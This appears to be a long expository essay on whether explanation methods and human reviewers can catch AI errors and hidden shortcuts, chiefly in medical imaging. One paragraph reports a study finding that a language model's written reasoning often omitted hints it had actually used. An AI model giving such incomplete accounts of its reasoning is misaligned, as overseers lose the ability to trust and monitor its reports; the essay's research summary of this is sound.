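To test whether explanations reveal a hidden shortcut, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built such models by altering the training images. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dogs labelled by breed. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each set, such as the hands of children before puberty.

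They then checked that the model had learned to rely on the tag. They counted it as relying on the tag if adding the tag to other images moved more than 85% of them into the tagged class. They counted a model as normal if none of the three signals moved more than 10% of images.

The researchers compared saliency maps on a scale of visual similarity, where two random images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, across four gradient-based methods:

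| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Shortcut model, film with a tag: the map against an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Normal model, film with a tag: the map against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Film without a tag: the shortcut model's map against the normal model's | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The top row is encouraging because a developer who suspects that a model uses the tag, and looks at films that have one, can see the model using it. The middle row shows that she could also easily be misled, since the normal model's maps moderately highlighted the tag even though the model did not use it.

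The bottom row represents a reviewer who does not know about the tag and is looking at films without one. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps were not very similar, but she has only one model, so she has no normal map to compare with hers. Even if she had one, the difference would not point to a tag, because there is no tag on the film.

None of the methods reliably showed that the model relied on the background blur. Of the signals tested, the blur is the closest to imperceptible, although people can see it if they look for it. Reliance on a signal that experts cannot detect should be even harder to reveal.

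The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants looked at the outputs of a dog-breed classifier, with or without explanations, and said how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
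|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw saliency maps or concept scores rated the shortcut model somewhat lower than the normal one, so the explanations did raise some doubt. But a 3 is the middle of the scale, and only the group with both a warning and concept scores rejected the shortcut model. People who were warned but saw only the predictions even preferred the shortcut model to the normal one. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and judging a dog classifier differs from checking a diagnosis.

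*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. This could well be true for a developer who can train several versions of a model and measure how far their explanations differ, but a hospital with a single finished product has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

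*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and Integrated Gradients have limits that better engineering cannot remove. Better engineering might still fix the other failures described so far.

They consider feature attributions with two properties. An attribution is complete if its values add up to the difference between the model's score for a case and its average score on some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone. Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have them.

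The reviewer wants to know something else, which is whether the score would change if this feature were slightly different. Completeness ties the attribution to how the model behaves across the whole baseline, including patients very unlike this one. Suppose three predictors read a single feature that is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and this patient's value is 0. All three give a score of 0 to anyone whose value is more than 0.5 away from the patient's. Closer in, they differ:

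| Score near this patient | This patient's score | Average score | SHAP value | Effect of a small increase in *x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 0.5 + *x* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Score rises |
| 0.5 − *x* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Score falls |

A SHAP value of 0.25 is therefore compatible with a score that rises, falls or stays the same. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a model can combine any attribution value with any behaviour for inputs close to the patient's.

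The theorem concerns anyone who uses the attribution alone to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "it ignores this feature" and "it responds to it". Let sensitivity be the chance of recognising a model that responds, and specificity the chance of clearing one that does not, each in the worst case over all the models allowed. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit. No rule based on the attribution can guarantee anything better.

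The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood the reviewer is asking about, and a single training example is enough to satisfy this. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to behave one way near the patient and quite differently elsewhere, which is true of reasonably large neural networks but not of linear models.

The worst case may never occur in networks trained on real data, where a high SHAP value could usually mean that the feature matters. The researchers tested this with small networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had correctly predicted if the score would respond. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient,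 sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The image experiments used no medical images and treated single pixels as features, which is finer than anything a radiologist would ask about, though the theorem also extends to groups of pixels. The theorem has an exception for sufficiently small changes, where the plain gradient always gives the right answer because it measures the effect of such changes. Removing a token or clearing a patch of haze is too large a change for this exception to apply.

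In practice, people draw the inference that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the trial's survival result.

They instead suggest the cruder method of changing the feature many times and checking whether the model's score responds. For ten pixels under a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 trials, which a computer can run, would detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, provided that the score cannot change too abruptly. But the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits a watermark but not a signal spread over 100,000 pixels. Someone also has to suspect the watermark before they can test for it.

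### Explaining a decision or debugging a model

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam make the best-known case against explanations in medicine. They argue that current methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more trustworthy. A doctor reading a heat map has to guess what the model found in the hot region, and she will tend to guess whatever she would have looked for herself. They recommend testing the model's performance thoroughly as a more direct route to safety, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use.

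The tests support doubts about using explanation methods to check individual decisions. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* also quotes Saporta's team as saying that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

Defenders of explanation methods can cite their record in debugging. In a well-known demonstration, Ribeiro and colleagues used a method called LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A developer can look at hundreds of maps, form a guess, and test it by pasting snow behind a husky to see whether the model calls it a wolf. If the maps misled her, the experiment will show it. A radiologist with one patient and one map cannot run such a test, and must either act on the map or ignore it.

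These two positions are compatible, because an unreliable clue is still useful when it is easy to test. Even for debugging, though, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) limit the advice to visible signals. They recommend choosing inputs that contain the suspected signal and computing the attribution for the class that the signal is supposed to favour. A developer who doesn't know the signal can't do either.

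### Naming features inside the network

If a map can't say which property of a place mattered, it makes sense to look inside the network, where different properties may have separate representations. Concept methods begin with a human idea. To test a model for "blurred background" with TCAV, the concept method in the 2022 study, a researcher collects some images with blur and some without. She records the network's internal numbers for each image and finds the direction, *v*, that best separates the two groups. She then asks how often moving an image's internal numbers a little in that direction would raise the score for a given class:

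TCAV score = share of the class's images for which the score rises along *v*

This method identifies a property rather than a location, which is an advance on a heat map. It detected the hospital tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. It detected the blur poorly, even though the researchers had specified exactly what to test for. When they left the shortcut out of the list of concepts, the scores for the remaining concepts did not indicate a problem.

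Concept methods do not require anyone to see the signal. A researcher could sort X-rays by the patient's recorded race, or by scanner, and find a direction in the model's activations that separates the groups. But she cannot be sure that the direction represents only race or only the scanner. If Black patients had bedside X-rays more often, a direction labeled "race" would partly represent the patient's position.

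Sparse autoencoders reverse the procedure and look for features before anyone has named them. They are now a common tool for studying language models. The autoencoder is a small extra network that takes a list of internal numbers, *a*, from the model and rewrites it as a longer list, *h*, in which almost every entry is zero:

h = max(0, W·a + b), with a ≈ V·h

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *V* so that the short list can be rebuilt from the long one while few of the long list's entries are active at once. Researchers hope that each entry then stands for one recognisable thing. To label an entry, a person looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

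The label a researcher gives to a unit inside a model is a hypothesis, and can easily be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A researcher finds an internal unit that makes the model choose the masculine form. The training data can't show whether the unit represents "doctor" or "male", because every example fits both labels. If it represents "doctor", the model is guessing gender from a job, but if it represents "male", there may be nothing wrong.

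To decide between the two interpretations, the researcher needs sentences that fit only one of them, such as one about a male nurse or a female doctor. A hospital could do the same with a feature that is active on films of very ill patients taken at the bedside, which might mean "severe illness" or "portable machine". Both interpretations fit the original films, so studying those further would not help to settle the question, but films of healthy volunteers taken on a portable machine would.

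Lee and colleagues argue that a label deserves trust only if it could turn out false, holds up on new kinds of input and predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. They find that current features often don't meet this standard. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. In one case they describe, a feature for refusing requests, found in data formatted as chats, did not carry over to ordinary web text. The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its training data. Their position paper draws on other people's experiments, mostly with language models, so it doesn't show how often labels fail in medical imaging.

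The approach works better where experts can supply the labels in advance. Lee and colleagues mention a model for knee arthritis that first predicts a list of clinical concepts and then bases its grade on them. Its performance improved considerably when experts corrected the predicted concepts, but such a list can contain only things that doctors have words for.

The hardest case is a feature that experts can't recognize in the images. If the twenty X-rays that activate it most strongly look like any others to a radiologist, she can't identify it by looking. Someone can still compare it with the records, and may find that it tracks the scanner, the year or the patient's age. A developer can also switch it off and measure how the diagnoses change, without knowing what it represents. This shows how much the feature affects the diagnoses, but not whether it is a sign of disease.

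A language model can write out its reasoning in plain words, which avoids the need for labels, but the account may omit what the model used to reach its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic report, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned a hint in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had used one. Newer models may omit less, but a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether something is missing.

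## How well do people review predictions they cannot check for themselves?

In experiments, people have reviewed model predictions poorly, even though an expert could in principle have spotted the errors in most of these studies. Clinicians often accepted wrong outputs that the available evidence contradicted, and radiologists gave too little weight to a model that was more accurate than most of them. Reviewers would probably do no better with errors from a signal they can't perceive.

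### A biased model, with and without explanations

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians avoid being misled by a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was the cause.

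Each clinician saw two cases without a prediction, as a baseline, and six with one. A standard model made three of the six predictions, and a model with a systematic bias made the other three. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
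| No model | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points, which could easily be chance (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). They may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up the full loss.

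The explanations did show what was wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This gave clinicians who looked at them a reason to doubt the prediction, and the clinicians also had the patient's symptoms and test results.

Many participants may not have known to be suspicious. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that nearly 67% of them were unaware that models could be systematically biased. Telling them might not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, mentions research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even when they had heard that the system was unreliable.

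### Experience and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should have led to another answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how it varies with experience. In their study, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the product did not exist. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

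| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, a typical very experienced radiologist got five or six right, and an inexperienced one got two or three.

The drop probably exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions. The radiologists scored 80% when the suggestions were correct, and those suggestions may have helped them, so part of the drop could come from losing that help. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring accuracy without a model. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer simulation with radiology residents, has a related weakness. It counted every answer that matched the wrong suggestion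 as automation bias, even if the resident would have made the same mistake alone.

The radiologists also had good reason to trust the suggestions. A system that is wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, so the opening run was strong evidence that the system was more accurate than it really was. A hospital could create the same false confidence without deception if a predictor worked well for a year and then became less accurate when the hospital changed its scanners.

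In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study, false AI marks influenced inexperienced readers the most. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On some scans, the software marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the marks, but only 23% with them. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

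The software mistakenly marked some normal variants, such as a small widening where one artery branches off another. Specialists learn to recognise these, which may be why the marks didn't sway them. If so, experience helped because it let them judge the marks for themselves, and it would help less when a model relies on a signal that no specialist has learned to see.

A reader who agrees with the software may also be deferring to it, in which case the hospital does not have an independent second opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents explained why they revised mammogram readings after seeing an AI result. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

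### Giving a good model too little weight

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. The most detailed evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone and others with a model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both.

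The model's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying its predictions. Yet seeing those predictions did not improve their performance on average. Seeing the clinical history did, reducing their average error by 4%.

When the radiologists saw the model's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the model's shrank by about 18%. The predictions helped when the model was confident that a disease was absent and hurt when the model was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

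To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner. They worked with odds, the chance that the disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = b · (evidence from the model) + d · log(her own odds)

The model's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its score is if the patient has the disease than if he doesn't. An ideal reasoner would set both *b* and *d* to 1 and count only evidence that she didn't already have. The best-fitting estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reasoner would.

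Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, and the model gives a score that is nine times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If the model's evidence doesn't overlap with hers, she should raise her estimate to 69%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to 34%.

The radiologists also treated the model's score as independent of their own assessments, although both were based on the same film. If a radiologist has already noticed a hazy patch and the model responds to the same patch, she learns little from the score, but the radiologists still shifted their assessments towards it. This double counting can explain how accurate predictions made some readings worse. Underweighting the predictions can't explain this alone, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

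The balance of these mistakes might be different with an imperceptible signal. A score based on something the radiologist can't see overlaps less with her own reading, so it would be closer to the separate evidence that radiologists assume it is. The main mistake would then be giving the score too little weight, if the signal is a real sign of disease. Giving it little weight would protect her if the signal is a shortcut, but she can't tell which it is.

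The experiment could not have shown the benefit of such a signal, because Agarwal and colleagues took the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. A model that found a disease none of them could see would have received a lower accuracy score for it.

Radiologists trusted the machine too much in Dratsch's study and too little in Agarwal's, but the two findings may not conflict. Dratsch's group saw a definite rating from a system that had been right all ten times before, while Agarwal's group saw probabilities and had read about the model's performance beforehand. Individual results also varied widely around the averages, and 48% of the radiologists in Agarwal's sample did better with the model's help.

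The same variety appears in ordinary hospital work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked more than 100,000 scans and nearly 400 radiologists while a hospital system introduced software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software flagged, and others rejected almost none. The overall rejection rate fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. It may have fallen because the radiologists learned when the software was right, or just because they got used to agreeing with it.

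### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

Simple arithmetic shows how a reviewer who is good at her job can make a good model worse. Suppose she can't tell when the model is right. She accepts a share *a* of its outputs and gives her own answer for the rest. If the model is right with probability *M* and she is right with probability *H*, then

joint accuracy = a · M + (1 − a) · H

If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer is right 80% of the time, and *a* = 0.7, their joint accuracy is 0.63 + 0.24, or 87%. This is better than the reviewer alone but worse than the model alone. Changing *a* can't raise the joint accuracy above 90%, because a weighted average is never higher than the larger of the two numbers.

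The formula assumes that her choice of which outputs to accept is unrelated to whether the model's answer, or her own, is correct. It works whether or not she and the model tend to make mistakes on the same patients. The assumption fails if she can see signs of an error, such as clear lungs on a film the model scored as pneumonia. It also fails if she knows her own strengths and overrules the model mainly on the kinds of cases she reads well.

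To beat the model, though, she has to be good at telling its wrong outputs from its right ones. Suppose her own answers are right 80% of the time, whether or not the model is right. She then has to reject wrong outputs at more than 2.25 times the rate at which she rejects right ones. This threshold is the model's odds of being right (9 to 1) divided by hers (4 to 1). If she rejects 30% of outputs overall, she has to reject 60% of the wrong ones and no more than 27% of the right ones to match the model. For a model that is right 98% of the time, the threshold is more than 12.

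Reviewing at random still gives some protection if the model fails. If the model's accuracy falls to 60% at a new hospital and the reviewer still accepts 70% of its outputs, joint accuracy is 66%, 6 points better than the model alone. When the model works normally, her review lowers accuracy by 3 points. On accuracy alone, the review would be worthwhile only if the model failed in this way more than a third of the time, although a hospital might accept the loss to avoid a disaster.

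### What many experiments have in common

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

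The combination of people and AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. People would score 69% if they accepted the AI's answer about 78% of the time without knowing when it was right. Another task in the same experiment was classifying photographs of birds. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%. Blind acceptance would give a score between 73% and 81%, so these people must have had some idea of when to trust the AI.

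Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on help. This seems plausible, and it would make people worse at reviewing predictions based on signals they cannot perceive. People can often see from looking at a bird that the suggested species is wrong, but most have little idea what gives away a fake hotel review.

The team has since published an automated update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers' own checks covered only 30 papers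 at each stage. Still, the update found the same pattern in a nearly separate set of studies with newer systems.

Explanations made no significant difference in the earlier analysis, but in the newer one, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. Generative AI can give explanations in ordinary sentences, which may be easier to use than a heat map. But the newer comparison is exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

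An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping reviewers spot errors. If the model is more accurate than the reviewer, anything that makes her accept more of its outputs will improve their joint accuracy, even if it is just persuasive. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, researchers have to look at wrong outputs separately, as Jabbour and colleagues did. The gain in accuracy may also be small. In a study that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews, 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a saliency map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant.

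### Letting people question the model

A reviewer might do better if she could test the model herself instead of looking at a fixed explanation. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, let people do this in three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and what a person's profession was, based on a short biography. Each task had 1,296 online participants. Some could change a defendant's age or delete a word from a biography and see how the prediction changed. Others saw only fixed highlights or got no help.

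Interactive explanations did not make people more accurate. In the two tasks about defendants, participants found them more useful than fixed ones, but also paid more attention to features such as age and race and were less likely to pick out the features that mattered most. They made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the explanations reinforced people's existing biases.

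The experiment also tested whether people help more on unfamiliar cases, meaning those unlike the model's training data. The pretrial model, for example, was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, and half of the test cases involved younger defendants. On familiar cases, people with AI did worse than the AI alone in all three tasks. On unfamiliar ones, the gap generally narrowed, but people with AI never clearly beat the AI. People became relatively more useful mainly because the model got worse. In the pretrial task, its accuracy fell from 68.4% on familiar cases to 55.0% on unfamiliar ones, while unaided people's accuracy fell from 60.9% to 55.9%.

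Interviews from a pilot study suggest that participants tended to reject a prediction when its explanation went against their intuition. One participant, for example, wondered why the model treated a violent charge as a sign that the defendant would keep to the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest the reason may be that people facing serious consequences behave more carefully.

Reviewers who reject whatever seems implausible will catch some shortcuts, but they will also reject real signals that nobody can explain yet. A doctor who applied this rule to retinal photographs might reject a correct warning of heart disease because she couldn't see anything in the eye to support it. Her intuition gives her almost no basis for accepting or rejecting a prediction that relies on a signal she can't perceive.

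### Errors that nobody could have seen

The mammograms, brain scans and respiratory cases in these experiments all contained evidence that an expert could have used to reject a wrong output. None of the experiments was designed around a signal that experts can't perceive. How far the results apply elsewhere depends on whether the reviewer can reach the answer without the model.

If a pneumonia predictor uses an imperceptible shortcut, the radiologist can still read the lungs, so her position is much like that of the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. Those clinicians could see from the explanations that the model was using something irrelevant, yet most of the harm remained. A radiologist who gets no such hint has even less reason to doubt the output.

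A reviewer is in a much weaker position when she cannot check the answer, as when the model predicts future disease. The closest case among these studies is probably the detection of deceptive text. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance, and an AI about 87%. If a reviewer with that accuracy accepted a random 70% of the AI's answers and replaced the rest with her own, joint accuracy would be about 76%, 11 points below the AI alone. To match the AI, she would have to reject its wrong answers at more than six times the rate at which she rejected its right ones.

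It would be unfair to call her failure automation bias, because the term implies that her own evidence should have led her to another answer, and here it supports none. Accepting the output may be her most sensible choice, even when it turns out to be wrong. Training her to be more sceptical could make her reject more outputs without making her better at choosing which ones to reject.

Researchers could test this directly by training two predictors, one that relies on a real sign of disease and one that relies on an artificial pattern too faint to see. They would first confirm that radiologists can't detect the pattern even with practice. They would then randomly assign each radiologist to review outputs from one of the predictors, and compare how often the two groups reject correct and incorrect outputs. The correct diagnoses would have to come from later outcomes or other tests, not from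 a panel reading the same films, and each radiologist would also need to read some films unaided.

*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2025 trial, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to watch a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman, before they used an AI system. A similar design could test whether reviewers notice that a predictor treats groups differently. The physicians could see the patient's race and sex, but in a test of hidden attributes, researchers would vary the attribute that the predictor responds to without showing it to reviewers.

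## Can experts be taught to see what the model sees?

Experts can learn part of what a model detects. In one experiment, ophthalmologists who could not tell men's eyes from women's in retinal photographs judged about two in three pairs correctly after 15 minutes of training. The best models judge about 97 in 100 pairs correctly. But a person who has learned to see a difference between two groups still doesn't know whether the model relies on that difference.

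### From a heat map to a hypothesis

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) used explanation methods as a source of hypotheses to test. They trained a network to predict sex from 3,306 photographs of healthy retinas. Its AUC was 0.66 and 0.73 on unseen photographs from two sources.

They then made saliency maps, which mostly highlighted the optic disc, the blood vessels and, to some extent, the fovea, the spot at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. These maps were weak evidence because they were made with Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. *Interpretable gender classification using BagNets* (2021) also points out that maps in the original retinal study highlighted much the same parts of the eye for almost every trait.

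A second technique, feature visualisation, was more informative. It alters a photograph step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The male versions grew thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. In the female versions, the disc faded. Delavari and colleagues guessed that vessels and discs are more prominent in men, and turned this into 14 predictions that software could check, such as men having a larger disc or a greater total length of vessels.

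### Testing the guesses on new eyes

The team measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs and reported that nine differed between the sexes as predicted. They measured nine again in another 400 photographs, correcting for the number of tests, and five held up. The table shows how far apart the averages for men and women were, in standard deviations:

| What men's eyes had | First 100 photographs | Next 400 photographs |
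|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| A darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| More vessel cover in the upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 |

All five differences shrank in the second round, as usually happens when researchers pick the largest effects from a small sample and measure them again. Four of the five had been more than three times as large in the first round, which is a good argument for running the second.

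The evidence is a little weak even for the five surviving differences. The reported p-values match tests for a difference in one direction only, which is fair for predictions that named a direction. Only three of the five would have passed tests that allowed for either direction, assuming that half of the 400 photographs were of men. The count is also slightly off, because the results for the first 100 photographs contain ten significant differences, not nine. The second round leaves out one of the ten, the vessel cover around the fovea.

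### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then recruited 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and tried to pick the man's. Participants then had a short presentation on the cues and 50 practice pairs, with the right answer shown after each. Finally, they judged another 100 pairs without feedback.

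| | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| People without experience | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Neither group did better than chance at first. The original retinal study reported no such test, so this result is better evidence that ophthalmologists can't normally see the difference. But a score near chance doesn't establish that a signal is beyond human vision, since the same ophthalmologists scored well above chance a quarter of an hour later.

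It is less certain what they learned, because the five cues may be too weak to account for the final scores. Someone who counted branching points perfectly and used nothing else would pick the man's eye in about 58% of pairs like those in the 400 photographs. Using all five cues would give about 65% if they were independent, but they aren't, because an eye with more vessel branches usually has more branching points and a greater total length too. Yet participants scored 66% judging by eye. They may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been easier than average.

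A control group that practised with feedback but never heard about the cues would help to separate these explanations, but the experiment had none. It also had no group that only took the test twice, and no later test of whether the skill lasted. The 14-point gain is too large and consistent to be luck, but the presentation may explain only part of it.

### How much of the signal did they learn?

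The test used pairs, as an AUC does, so people's scores can be compared directly with the network's AUC. After training, people did about as well as the network that had supplied the cues. Delavari and colleagues take this as consistent with people having learned everything that could be learned from the network.

This network had learned little that experts could be taught, though. The model in the original retinal study was trained on about 540 times as many photographs and had an AUC of 0.97, 47 points above guessing. The ophthalmologists ended up 16 points above guessing, about a third as much. *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), published by the researchers' own Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute, quotes the claim that the work "opens the black box of AI". That overstates the result, because the network hadn't learned most of what the photographs contain,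 and nobody could extract from it what it hadn't learned.

Some of the missing signal may be in the fovea. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a model with an AUC of 0.93 predicted sex correctly for 85.4% of healthy eyes from another hospital, but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea. None of the five cues describes the fovea. The one prediction about its size failed in the second round, and the missing measurement was of the vessel cover around it.

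Measuring retinal photographs may reveal more about a person's sex than looking at them does. In an earlier study mentioned by Delavari and colleagues, Yamashita and colleagues measured about 40 features of the photographs and combined those that differed between the sexes, which classified 77.9% of eyes correctly. That figure may be too high, because the team tested all the features on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. Still, software can count every vessel and give each measurement its proper weight, which people can't do by eye.

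### Why experience gave no advantage

Ophthalmologists finished level with people who had never studied a retina, and did slightly worse than them during practice. Years of looking for disease had apparently taught the ophthalmologists nothing useful about identifying sex from a retina, which makes sense if they had never received feedback on it.

Delavari and colleagues compare this with work by Biederman and Shiffrar on telling male from female day-old chicks, a task thought to require long experience. Finding a simple distinguishing feature was the hard part, but once the researchers had found and explained one, beginners quickly did as well as professionals with years of practice.

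The comparison with chick sexing is encouraging but limited. Professional chick sexers could already do the job, so people could see the relevant feature, and using it was enough to match the experts. With retinal images, people using the cues they had learned still did far worse than the best models. If most of the remaining signal is a sum of hundreds of faint differences, there is no single feature to point out.

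### Images altered to change the model's output

Feature visualisation produces strange pictures and changes many things at once. A generated counterfactual is a more realistic version of the same idea. It shows what a patient's image would look like if it differed just enough to change the model's output. An expert can see both where the image changed and how.

Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, built such images for eight tasks, using retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays. They trained a classifier for each task, then a generator, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers and rebuilds the image from the list. The rebuilt image had to look like the original and get a similar output from the classifier. The second requirement forces the generator to keep details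 that affect the classifier's output, even faint ones.

The team then changed one number at a time and recorded the effect:

effect of number *k* = *C*( *G*(*s* + *d·eₖ*) ) − *C*( *G*(*s*) )

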